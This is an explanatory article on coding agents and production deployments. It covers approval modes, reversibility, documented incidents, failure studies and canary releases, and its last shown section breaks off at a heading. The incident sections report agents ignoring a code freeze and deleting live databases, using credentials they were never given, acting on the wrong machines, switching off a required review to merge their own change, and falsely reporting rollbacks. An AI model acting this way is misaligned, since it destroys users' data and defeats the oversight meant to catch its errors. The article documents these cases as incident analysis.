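# How coding agents should handle production deployments and irreversible changes

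## What a production deployment is, and which steps cannot be undone

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, issuing commands, editing files and calling online services until it has finished a software task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. An agent can run almost any command that its user could type into the same terminal, including commands that change production, the live system that real users and real data depend on. A deployment puts a new version of code, configuration or database structure into production.

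Engineers disagree about how to make a coding agent careful when it deploys changes. Some would rely mainly on staged releases, others on a review before each risky action, on hard limits outside the model, or on judgment learned in training. Others worry that an agent that keeps stopping to ask is not worth having. How much caution a step deserves depends on whether someone can undo it, which is not always obvious.

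### One change, from an edited file to the live system

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to add a box for delivery notes to the checkout page. The agent has to edit the page and write a database migration, which is a script that changes the structure of a database. This migration adds a column to the orders table.

The agent starts by editing files in the working directory, the folder on the developer's machine that holds the code. Nobody else can see these edits. When they look right, the agent commits them, which stores a permanent snapshot in Git, the program most software teams use to record versions of their code. A push then copies the commit to a shared repository, often on a hosting service such as GitHub, where colleagues can build on it.

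Next the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the main line of code, and a colleague reads it. Meanwhile a server builds the program and runs the tests, which is called continuous integration (CI). If the tests pass, the team installs the new version on staging, a copy of the live system without real customers, and tries the migration there. Finally, in production, the migration adds the column to the real orders table and the servers start running the new page. The team may still hide the box behind a feature flag, a setting that turns a feature on or off for some share of users without any new code.

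An agent with the right credentials can act at every one of these points. In its documentation Anthropic lists the actions that one mode of Claude Code blocks by default, and the list doubles as a map of the places where an agent can do damage:

- In the shared repository, the agent can force push, which overwrites the history that everyone else works from.
- At review, it can merge a pull request that no human has approved, or approve its own.
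- In the automated build, it can disable the checks, or change a workflow so that it passes a password to a new destination.
- In production, it can run a migration, ramp a feature flag, change the DNS records that direct visitors to the site, or tear down servers with a single `terraform destroy`.

One entry covers comments that act as commands. In some repositories, a bot deploys a pull request as soon as anyone comments "/deploy" on it. These are ordinary chores. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 69 families of test tasks drawn from documented incidents and tool behaviour. The tasks cover the whole deployment path, including deleting stale branches, cleaning build caches, removing expired build outputs and rolling back a staging release.

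One command can also carry out several of these steps. Many teams set up their systems to deploy automatically when someone pushes to a particular branch, so a command that looks like saving work also releases it. Anthropic's defaults partly account for this. Claude Code may push to the repository's default branch without asking, but a push to another branch with a name like "production" gets a separate check. A team whose default branch deploys on every push would benefit from adding a rule that makes Claude Code ask first, which the product supports.

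### The agent loop, the harness and the approval modes

The model only produces text, and the program around it, called the harness, does everything else. Bolin (2026) describes the cycle in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running a shell command. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

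A command the model proposes therefore has no effect until the harness runs it, which makes the harness a natural place for checks. OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes two kinds. The sandbox limits what a command can reach, such as the folders it can write to and whether it can use the network. The approval policy determines when Codex must ask before crossing those limits. In the usual setting for local work, Codex edits project files and runs routine commands freely, and asks when it needs to go further. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so tools that the user connects from outside must enforce their own limits. This gap matters for live systems because a database connector may well be one of those tools.

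Claude Code offers six modes, which run from confirming nearly everything to confirming nearly nothing.

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read project files and run read-only commands |
| Plan | Explore and write a plan; edits to the source wait for approval |
| Accept edits | Also edit, move and delete files inside the working directory |
| Don't ask | Only what needs no approval or what the user approved in advance; the harness refuses the rest |
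| Auto | Whatever a second model, the classifier, does not block |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything |

Even in the last of these, rules that forbid a specific command still apply, and Claude Code prompts before certain dangerous deletions unless the user has turned that prompt off.

Default settings for coding agents have moved towards autonomy. In August 2026, Anthropic announced auto mode as the default for most of its paid plans, and its documentation now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan. OpenAI lets Codex users choose who reviews approval requests. Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), nevertheless advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

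### Who can put it back

The simplest way to sort an agent's actions is by who could repair them.

The agent can undo some steps on its own. If the delivery-notes commit is faulty, the agent can revert it, which adds a new commit with the opposite change and leaves the history intact. It can also turn off a feature flag it has turned on. For file edits, the harness often keeps a copy of the original. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that Claude Code snapshots each file before changing it, so that the user can rewind. The same guide warns that Claude Code cannot checkpoint actions that affect databases, outside services or deployments.

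Undoing other actions requires a person and either a backup or hard work. A dropped table is the standard example. The agent can delete the shop's orders table with one line, but recovering it means finding a backup, choosing which moment to restore to, and checking the result, often with access the agent doesn't have.

A force push usually belongs here as well. Git normally accepts a push to a shared branch only if the new history contains all of the old. The `--force` option turns off that check, and Git's manual warns that it can make the shared repository lose commits. In an example from the tutorial *My guide to using the Git push command safely*, Bob force pushes without fetching his colleague Lilly's latest work and erases the record of her changes. The team can recover the missing commits from a recent copy of the branch on a colleague's machine. A safer option, `--force-with-lease`,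 rejects the push if the shared branch has changed since the user last fetched it. However, if a background program has already fetched a colleague's new commits, the check passes and the push overwrites them even if the user never saw them.

Then there are actions that nobody can undo. An action is irreversible if no means available in time to prevent harm will fully reverse its effects. The words "in time" matter, since a backup that takes two days to restore is of little use to a hospital that needs its records tonight. Four cases come up again and again:

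- **Uncommitted work.** `git reset --hard` makes the files in the working directory match an earlier snapshot. Edits that the developer never committed disappear, and Git has no copy of them.
- **Leaked secrets.** Once an agent has pushed a file containing a password, rewriting the repository's history does not call it back. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* lists the places where it may survive, among them colleagues' clones, forks and cached pages. GitHub's advice is to revoke the password first, which may solve the problem by itself. Nobody can revoke a customer's home address.
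- **Messages.** An email to ten thousand customers stays sent. The best available remedy is a second email.
- **Data deleted along with its backups.** In 2026 an agent working on a staging task for the company PocketOS deleted both the production database and the backups on the same storage volume. After a deletion like that, recovery depends on somebody having another copy elsewhere.

A user's request gives little hint of which kind of action will follow. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) notes that a plain instruction such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can mask a hard reset, a force push, or `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it.

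### The same command, harmless or ruinous

The same command can fall anywhere in this scheme depending on the state of the system when it runs, so a list of dangerous commands is not enough to classify a step.

Whether work lost to `git reset --hard` can be recovered depends on whether it was committed first. *Reset Demystified*, a chapter of Git's standard online handbook, breaks the command into three steps. Git moves the branch back to an earlier commit, resets the list of changes waiting for the next commit, and then overwrites the files in the working directory without checking whether they hold anything new. The handbook calls this "one of the very few cases where Git will actually destroy data". But if the developer had committed the latest version of a file, that version is still in Git's database, and anyone who knows where to look can recover it in a minute.

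Deleting the table of orders works the same way. If the shop has a backup from last night and has practised restoring it, it loses an hour of work and any orders placed since the backup. Without a backup, the business may not survive. If the backup is untested, the team will only find out whether it works when they try to restore the deleted table.

Anthropic's rules for auto mode reflect this dependence. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs `git status` and shows the classifier whether there is any. The rules let an agent reword the message of a commit it made in the same session, but block it from amending one it has already pushed. They also block a forced deletion whose target is a variable (a placeholder for a folder name) if the conversation doesn't give its value, because the command's text doesn't show what it would delete. An agent therefore has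 to check the system before it can know what a command will do, and checking is usually quick and safe.

A team can use the clones on colleagues' laptops to recover from a bad force push, but those clones also make a password leak permanent. GitHub warns that a colleague with an old clone can bring the secret back into a cleaned repository with an ordinary pull and push.

### Reversibility decays

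Some steps can be undone only for a limited time. Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery* shows how to use the reflog, Git's record of every position the user has been at, to find commits abandoned by a hard reset. But Git's periodic clean-up deletes data a few months old that no commit leads to any longer. The same clean-up on the shared server removes commits orphaned by a force push.

On a live system the window can be far shorter. Suppose the shop releases its new checkout page at nine in the morning and discovers at noon that the migration has scrambled customers' addresses. A rollback, meaning a return to the last version known to work, brings back the old page in minutes, though that page may not be able to read orders written by the new one. Rolling back the code doesn't repair the addresses. To do that, the team can restore the database as it stood at nine, but they would lose three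 hours of orders. At five past nine, they would have lost only five minutes of orders. By evening, the team may prefer to fix the addresses by hand, because restoring the database would now do more harm than the scrambled addresses.

An agent that reasons "we can always roll back" is therefore right about the code but may be wrong about the data, which gets harder to roll back the longer users keep writing to the system.

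### Irreversibility is not blast radius

Engineers use "blast radius" for the number of users, records or systems harmed if an action goes wrong. A large blast radius and irreversibility can each occur without the other, though people often confuse them and the worst accidents involve both.

A mistake can have a wide blast radius and still be almost entirely reversible. If an agent switches off the wrong feature flag, the checkout page may disappear for every customer at once, but if someone switches the flag back on five minutes later, the shop has lost only five minutes of sales. An agent that runs `git reset --hard` on a developer's laptop and wipes an afternoon of uncommitted work affects only one person, but the work is permanently lost.

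Researchers tend to put how far the damage spreads and whether it can be undone on a single scale. Ji and colleagues vary their test instructions between a contained setting and a shared one "where a mistake propagates to others and cannot be undone". Anthropic graded the harm that agents did in real sessions, giving 10 to company-wide, irreversible damage, 7 to something like deleting rows from a production database, and 0 to a fully reversible action confined to the local workspace. A combined scale is reasonable for measuring how bad an accident was, but it is less helpful for choosing a precaution. A staged rollout, which releases a change to a small share of users before the rest, would have kept the checkout page available to most customers, but it would not have helped the developer, whose files needed to be committed before the agent touched them.

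## What has gone wrong when coding agents reached live systems

Most of what the public knows about accidents with coding agents comes from posts by the people who lost data. In the two best-known cases, Replit and PocketOS, another company involved confirmed part of the account. Some of the other cases are known only from a single Reddit post.

### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Replit is a development platform whose agent writes and runs programs from plain-language requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing it and posting about it on social media. A "code and action freeze" was in force, meaning nothing in production should change, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval.

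The agent deleted the live database anyway. Fortune, relying on Lemkin's posts, reported the loss of records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent said it had run commands without authorization and had panicked when its queries came back empty. That explanation deserves little weight, because a model composes such an answer afterward from the conversation, and the answer may have little to do with why it acted.

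The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. If he had believed the agent, he might have permanently lost records that were still recoverable. *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data*, an August 2026 survey by Adversa AI, which sells security software for agents, adds that the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people.

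Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and called it unacceptable. The account of what the agent wrote to Lemkin comes from Lemkin's posts. Masad's wording suggests that the freeze failed because an agent in development could still reach the production database, so the freeze depended on the agent following instructions. Replit has since begun to separate development from production.

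### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a coding tool with a built-in agent. The accident probably happened on 24 April, the date given in Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*. Some reports give 25 April, possibly because they used the date of Crane's post, in which he wrote only that it happened "yesterday afternoon".

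While working on a routine task in staging, the agent ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an outside service, and it found one in an unrelated file. It then sent Railway a single deletion request. Railway's system required no confirmation, and the volume turned out to hold the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and also destroyed the volume's backups, because Railway kept them on the volume itself.

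Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reprints the agent's reply to Crane, in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume, or read Railway's documentation. It also cited a standing rule against destructive Git commands, such as a force push, unless the user asks for them. Read literally, that rule doesn't cover the request to a cloud provider that caused the damage.

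PocketOS was down for 30 hours. Rental firms could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars, and Crane spent a day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The company worked from a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data two days later. Railway told Live Science that it had restored everything and that it keeps disaster backups separate from the ones users see.

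Railway confirmed the loss and the recovery in a statement, but the explanation for the deletion comes from Crane's post and the agent's own text. Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor, for accepting a destructive request without confirmation and for where it kept the backups. Many readers of his post blamed Crane himself.

### The wrong database, the wrong machines, the wrong folder

In July 2026 a developer connected Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, directly to a website's live database. He let it study the code, run commands and fix problems with the database structure on its own. Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), uses the developer's Reddit post, the only first-hand account, to reconstruct what happened next.

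The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command in Prisma, a tool for managing database structure. The command empties a disposable "shadow" database and replays the project's migrations there to make its comparison, although its name suggests something harmless. The agent had given it the address of the production database as the shadow. Prisma emptied all 22 tables and began to rebuild the database from an outdated folder of migrations. Two tables disappeared because the old migrations did not include them.

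The agent noticed within minutes that it had destroyed the database and told the developer without being asked. According to Adversa AI, the developer had everything back within hours and described the site as a low-stakes test project.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model family, includes a similar case among several episodes from the company's internal use. A user authorized Sol, the largest model in the family, to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find those names where it looked, and without asking, it picked machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, killed their running processes and force-removed working copies of code. It stopped when the user objected, and acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be gone.

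This case is more troubling than the Prisma accident because Sol had direct evidence that these were not the machines the user had named, whereas Claude Opus 5 may not have recognized what its command would do. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to overeagerness and to the model treating anything the user hasn't clearly forbidden as allowed.

The September 2026 case has the weakest documentation of the group. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* cited a Reddit post, since deleted by its author, in reporting that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a developer's live project in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains more about how it happened, but it summarizes TechRadar, so the two articles amount to one unconfirmed account. In that account, the agent was repairing software for analysing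 stock-options data, which included rebuilding a testing environment. The environment contained junctions, which are Windows pointers to folders stored elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the working files. The deletion also ruined the project's Git repository, and the developer had no remote backup.

Slips as small as this recur in Adversa AI's survey, where six of the nine incidents mainly hit a developer's own machine:

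- Google's Antigravity agent set out to clear a cache inside a project folder. The folder's path contained spaces and the agent's command lost the quotation marks around it, so Windows read the path only as far as `D:\` and erased the whole drive.
- Claude Code, cleaning up an old repository, put `~/` at the end of a list of folders to delete. On a Mac that stands for the user's entire home directory.
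- Google's Gemini CLI tried to create a folder, failed, and took the failure for success. It then moved a set of files to the folder that did not exist, and each one overwrote the last.

A person could make any of these mistakes, but someone typing one command at a time would probably have checked each result before going on.

### The AWS outage and Amazon's objection

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their cloud spending, went down for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. According to Adversa AI, four people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had chosen to delete and recreate the whole environment in response to a problem in production. Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change to production, but it had inherited the unusually broad permissions of the engineer in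 charge, so the approval step was never triggered. Another engineer who was watching realized too late what was about to happen.

Amazon rejected this interpretation in a formal reply. It attributed the outage to a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. A spokesperson called AI's involvement a coincidence. Amazon also reported that no customer had inquired about the outage.

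In both accounts, somebody's permissions were too broad, but the accounts differ on whether it mattered that an agent was using them. Amazon's argument is reasonable, because a human engineer with that role could have skipped the second approval just as easily, and engineers do sometimes rebuild an environment from scratch. But the deletion also required a decision to use those permissions, and the newspaper's sources say Kiro made it. Outsiders can't determine how much the agent added to the risk without Amazon's internal logs.

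### Counting failures in everyday use

Nobody can tell from anecdotes how common such accidents are, so several groups of researchers have tried to count failures in real use. Their results look very different at first.

For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 GitHub issues, which are public problem reports filed by users, from the repositories of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, which left 789. Three people read those and confirmed 547. The researchers labelled each incident with one or more types and graded its severity from 1 to 5.

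Of the 547 incidents, 221 involved an agent violating an explicit instruction, which was the largest category. Destructive operations accounted for 134 and bypassed authorization for 100. In 86 cases the agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it had. The researchers rated 326 incidents high or critical in severity, and 170 incidents involved data loss. Over 65% of the incidents occurred during bug fixing, setup or configuration work.

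In one case, a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live service on Cloudflare, a hosting platform, and told it to add code without changing existing code. The agent changed a configuration file, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent claimed to have reverted the change, but the change was still there. The agent had also added a library without checking that it would run on Cloudflare. The library crashed production and forced an emergency rollback.

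In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 logs of ordinary sessions, which developers had made public, from 1,639 repositories. Most of the sessions were uneventful. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to look for every episode in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. A second pass discarded nearly half of the candidates for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

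In 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven episodes, or 0.07%, did damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of them the agent had crossed an explicit limit on what it was allowed to do. For instance, one agent finalized a release without confirmation, and another rewrote Git history and deleted uncommitted work. The damage reached systems outside the project in five of the 11 episodes, compared with about 3% of the easily reversed cases.

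Nearly 60% of failures are severe in one study, while fewer than one in a thousand are hard to reverse in the other. The gap is mostly because people report disasters more often than small mistakes. A developer whose agent misreads a request types a correction and moves on, which Tang and colleagues' method detects, whereas a developer who has lost three weeks of work files an issue on GitHub. The severity scales also differ, and Al Hasan and Biswas count $2,400 in wasted cloud fees as critical.

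The figure of 11 is uncertain. The model agreed with the human experts less on severity than on any other label, matching them in 64% of a sample of 100 episodes. A random sample that small would most likely contain no hard-to-reverse cases, so it provides almost no evidence of how well the model spots them. The method also misses any loss that the developer discovered after the session or never mentioned in the chat. Because the logs are public, they underrepresent private company projects, which probably include most of the systems where a bad deployment would be expensive.

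The share of serious damage was low partly because developers stepped in. In 91% of the episodes where the log showed the outcome, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected. Tang and colleagues doubt that this protection will last as agents work for longer stretches without supervision, and their data give this some support. Damage by agents run from a terminal reached outside systems in 7.8% of cases, compared with 1.6% for agents inside a code editor. However, the two groups did different kinds of work, so the terminal may not be the reason for the difference.

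The most common failure in both studies was violating a developer's explicit constraint, which made up 38% of Tang and colleagues' episodes and 40% of Al Hasan and Biswas's incidents. The category is broad and even includes agents that kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop. Still, the findings suggest that agents often don't follow written rules such as Lemkin's freeze.

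Another group of researchers looked for agents that weaken the checks on their own work. One language model judged about 8,600 real transcripts, and a second challenged every case that the first had called severe. A case was severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or its consequences serious, and pushing unreviewed code straight to production qualified. In the public part of the data, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case. In one of these sessions, a repository required an approving review before any merge into its main branch. The agent switched off the requirement, merged its own change, which triggered an automatic deployment, and then switched the requirement back on.

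The 1.9% includes sessions with flagrant conduct that had no consequences, so it is not the share of sessions with an unreviewed release. Almost half of the severe cases came from one user's sessions. The public transcripts come from a collection that Tang and colleagues also used, so the two results are not independent.

None of these figures is a rate per deployment, because none of the three groups counted all the releases that agents carried out, including the successful ones. Tang and colleagues' numbers work out to roughly one hard-to-reverse episode per 1,900 sessions, but many sessions never touch production, and the risk in those that do could be far higher. The groups also didn't measure how often human engineers cause the same damage doing the same work. It is therefore still unknown whether agents are more dangerous than the engineers they replace.

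### The same few causes

Four causes turn up repeatedly in the six main incidents. A dash in the table means that the published accounts don't settle the point.

| Incident | Wrong target | Borrowed credentials | Excessive permissions | Backups lost with the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | – | – | Yes | No |
| AWS, December 2025 | No | Inherited from an engineer | Yes | No |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
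| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sol's virtual machines, 2026 | Yes | – | – | – |
| 48,000 files, September 2026 | Yes | – | – | Yes |

In most of the cases where an agent acted on the wrong target, the action would have been routine on the right one. People empty shadow databases and delete old test folders every day. The agent relied on a label, or on an assumption about what the label meant, without checking the target itself. A read-only query would probably have shown that the "staging" volume also belonged to production.

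**Borrowed credentials.** Other agents besides the one at PocketOS have gone looking for credentials. OpenAI describes a case in which a remote job could not read its files in the cloud. Sol searched hidden folders on the local machine for stored credentials, copied an access token to the remote host and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running but had not mentioned moving credentials between machines. In one of Al Hasan and Biswas's reports, an agent debugging an authorization error took secrets from a server's configuration file and put them into a web request, which exposed them in an outside service's logs. All three agents had just been denied access and treated the denial as a fault to repair. An access error during a deployment may be the clearest sign that an agent should stop and ask.

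Some agents had more permissions than their tasks required. The PocketOS token could delete a storage volume, although the agent's task didn't require it. Claude Opus 5 had full rights over a live database when it could have worked on a copy. Often nobody has decided to give the agent this much access, and it runs with its user's permissions, as Kiro did.

**Storing backups with the data** makes accidents worse, though not more likely. AWS rebuilt its environment from backups and templates, and the developer whose tables were emptied recovered because copies existed elsewhere. The owner of the 48,000 files had kept the project's history inside the folder the agent was deleting. PocketOS had the same problem until Railway found another copy.

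False reports made several of these accidents worse. Lemkin's agent wrongly told him that his data could not be recovered, and the Cloudflare developer's agent wrongly said that it had undone its change. In 23% of the episodes Tang and colleagues studied, the agent gave an inaccurate account of its own work, and that share was growing even as the overall rate of problems fell. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, reported the emptied tables immediately. Because the time for repair is short, a prompt and accurate report can matter almost as much as a backup.

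## The case for staged release: canaries, health checks and rollback

Release engineers, who move new code from a repository into a live system, don't rely on programmers to avoid mistakes. Hilton's *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (2017) explains that Google's reliability engineers have seen so many releases cause outages that they now assume any release may contain a bug. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's workbook for these engineers, traces most of the company's incidents to a push of new software or configuration. The remedy is to keep each change small, release it to a few users first, monitor the results and be able to roll it back.

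Staged release is attractive for coding agents because nobody has to decide how far to trust the agent. A broken checkout page raises a shop's error rate whoever wrote it. Dauginis and Chen make this case in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, using CloudKitchens, which releases over 80% of its service updates to a small share of traffic first. Careful human inspection has so far kept the quality of AI-written code from slipping there, but they expect companies to want a lighter process as the volume of code grows.

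### More releases, and more failed ones

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveyed nearly 5,000 people on software teams in June and July 2025. In its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), people who relied more on AI reported faster delivery than otherwise similar people who relied on it less. They also reported more instability, which DORA measures by how many deployments need immediate repair and how many are unplanned fixes for an incident. A year earlier, DORA had estimated that each 25% rise in AI adoption went with 1.5% less throughput and 7.2% more instability, so only the association with throughput has reversed.

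DORA found no evidence that unstable releases did less harm where people used more AI, as might be expected if faster repairs made up for more failures. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout.

These comparisons are between people who answered the same questionnaire, and DORA is careful not to call them proof that AI causes failed releases. We can also learn little about agents from them. The journalist Jennifer Riggins, interviewed in Coelho's *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (2026), recalls that 61% of the developers surveyed had never interacted with one. No newer edition will settle the matter, because DORA has dropped its 2026 survey, according to Circei's *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (2026).

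Most of the figures since then come from companies that sell measurement tools. DX's *State of AI impact in engineering Q2 report* describes failure rates that now swing by three percentage points at many organizations, against an industry benchmark of 4%. *Ten takeaways from the AI Engineering Report 2026* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes a vendor's report in which the probability of an incident per merged change more than tripled. The direction agrees with DORA's, but the tripling needs better evidence than a vendor's claim.

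The growing number of releases would be a reason to worry even if agents wrote code as well as people do. Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day by September, according to figures that Coelho reprints. If a smaller team grew by the same factor, from 25 releases a day to 300, and 4% of releases still failed, as in DX's benchmark, it would go from one failed release a day to 12. Spotify changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity after its monthly merged changes more than doubled, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

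### Dropping a column without breaking the shop

The online shop from earlier stores each delivery address as a single line of text in the `address` column of its orders table. The courier company now wants the street, city and postcode separately, so a developer tells the agent to split the addresses into new columns and drop the old one.

If the agent did all of this in one short migration, it would work on the developer's laptop but cause failures in production, where the servers don't all switch to the new code at the same instant. Any server still running the old version would query a column that no longer exists, and its checkouts would fail. If the new version turned out to be faulty, the team couldn't recover by rolling back, because every server would then query the missing column.

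A careful agent starts by finding out which database it is connected to. The PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only staging, so a label is not enough. The agent can query the database for its name and server address, then look for something only the production database would contain, such as an order placed in the last minute. It also has to check what the developer authorized. The task plainly includes writing the migration, but it may not include running it in production tonight. If the request leaves that open, the agent should ask.

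Next comes a dry run, a rehearsal that leaves the live system untouched. On staging, the agent runs the migration and records how many addresses it fails to split, how long it locks the table, and what else depends on the old column. Two traps here are easy to fall into:

- In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, a developer can rehearse a change inside a transaction and then cancel it. In MySQL, another one, dropping a column takes effect at once and cancels nothing, so the same "rehearsal" on a live MySQL server would delete the data.
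- PostgreSQL refuses to drop a column if a saved query, called a view, still uses it. The error message suggests adding the word `CASCADE`, which deletes the view as well. An agent that treats errors as obstacles will probably take the suggestion, when the refusal has just told it that someone still needs the column.

Then the agent tests the backup by restoring it. An incident in January 2017 at GitLab, which hosts code for other companies, showed why having a backup job proves little. An engineer trying to repair a standby copy of the main database ran a deletion command on the machine holding the live data instead. He stopped it within a second or two, but only about 4.5 of 300 gigabytes remained.

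GitLab's public postmortem explains why its safeguards didn't help. The regular backup had been failing because the backup program was an older version than the database. The receiving mail system rejected the warning emails because they lacked a valid signature. Nobody had switched on disk snapshots for the database servers. GitLab recovered only because the same engineer had happened to take a snapshot for staging about six hours earlier. Copying it back took about 18 hours. The company estimated that it had lost about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

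For the shop, a real test means restoring last night's backup to a spare server, counting the orders, checking that yesterday's are there and timing the whole process. If it takes four hours, the team should expect recovery from a mistake to take about that long. The restored copy is also the best place to repeat the dry run, since staging rarely contains addresses as unusual as those real customers enter. The agent should be able to start this test but not delete the backup. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the general rule that recovery data must be stored where the failure it guards against can't reach it.

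Once the agent has made sure it can undo the change, it adds the new structure before removing the old one. Engineers call this pattern "expand and contract", and it splits one migration into six releases.

| Release | Database | Code | The way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add three empty columns | No change | Remove the empty columns |
| 2 | No change | Write each address in both forms, read the old one | Return to the earlier code |
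| 3 | Copy existing addresses into the new columns, in batches | No change | Clear the new columns and copy again |
| 4 | No change | Read the new columns, still write both forms | Return to the earlier code |
| 5 | Allow `address` to be empty | Stop writing the old form | Refill `address` from the new columns, then return to the earlier code |
| 6 | Drop `address` | No change | Restore from a backup |

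At every step before the last, the previous version of the code still runs against the current database, so a rollback works. The column is deleted in a separate release, when no program should still be using it. The drawback is that a change the agent could have written in ten minutes takes several weeks. An agent that thinks it must delete the column to finish its task has a reason to rush the only release that can't be undone. Because an agent usually works in a single session and may remember nothing of it afterwards, it should finish the early releases, leave a written plan for the others and report the job as incomplete.

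### The canary and its arithmetic

A canary is the first small share of traffic or machines to receive a new version. The name comes from the birds that miners carried underground to warn them of toxic gas. The team compares the canary with everything still on the old version, which serves as the control.

A canary can't test the deletion because all the servers use the same orders table, so the column can't be missing for only 1% of them. Google warns that a canary and its control may share a data store, so that a bad canary harms both. The shop can, however, try release 4, the code that no longer reads the old column, on a small share of traffic. If that code then runs well on all the servers for long enough, dropping the column should change nothing.

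Suppose the shop handles 1,000 requests a second and 0.1% of them normally fail. A 1% canary receives 10 requests a second, or 6,000 in ten minutes. If the new version fails 5% of the time, the canary produces 6,000 × 4.9% = 294 extra failures in that time. A full release would produce 29,400 in the same ten minutes.

That canary raises the shop's overall failure rate only from 0.1% to about 0.15%, which the team could mistake for normal variation. Google therefore advises separating the figures by version, so that the team can compare the canary's 5% failure rate with the control's 0.1%.

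Smaller faults take longer to find. The number of requests needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the normal failure rate and p₂ the rate on the canary. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a real difference. Because the difference is squared in the denominator, halving it makes the test several times longer.

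| Failure rate on the canary (normal rate 0.1%) | Requests needed in each group | Time with a 1% canary | Time with a 10% canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 160 | 16 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 0.2% | about 23,500 | 39 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 0.15% | about 78,400 | 2 hours 11 minutes | 13 minutes |

The first row is approximate because the formula is less reliable with so few requests, but a disaster does show up almost immediately. The doubled failure rate in the second row takes 39 minutes to detect but causes only about 24 extra failures in that time.

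A team with many agents may run short of time for canaries. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time on a service, because overlapping canaries make each other's metrics harder to interpret. At 39 minutes each, a service can run at most 36 a day. A team whose agents produce more changes than that can bundle several together, which makes a fault harder to locate, or use a larger canary, which exposes more customers. It can also accept that small faults will get through. Splitting the system into services that release independently also helps, but is a large project.

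Very small services have the opposite problem. At one request a second, a 1% canary would take about 27 days to detect the same doubling. A company with a service that small will get more protection from tested backups and compatible database changes.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration file to everyone at once. Its security software runs deep inside Windows and frequently receives such files, which describe new threats. CrowdStrike tested new versions of the software in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version behind, but neither protection covered the configuration files. According to the company's root cause analysis, the faulty file made the software look for a 21st input when it had received only 20. The software read memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed.

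CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but the rollback didn't help many of the machines that had already crashed. They couldn't stay running long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected. Starting with 1% of those machines would still have exposed about 85,000, so a first stage on CrowdStrike's own computers would have been better. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged release for these files.

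An agent is likely to distinguish code from "just configuration" because so many teams do, but a change to either is a release when it reaches a live system.

### Gates, and a trigger written in advance

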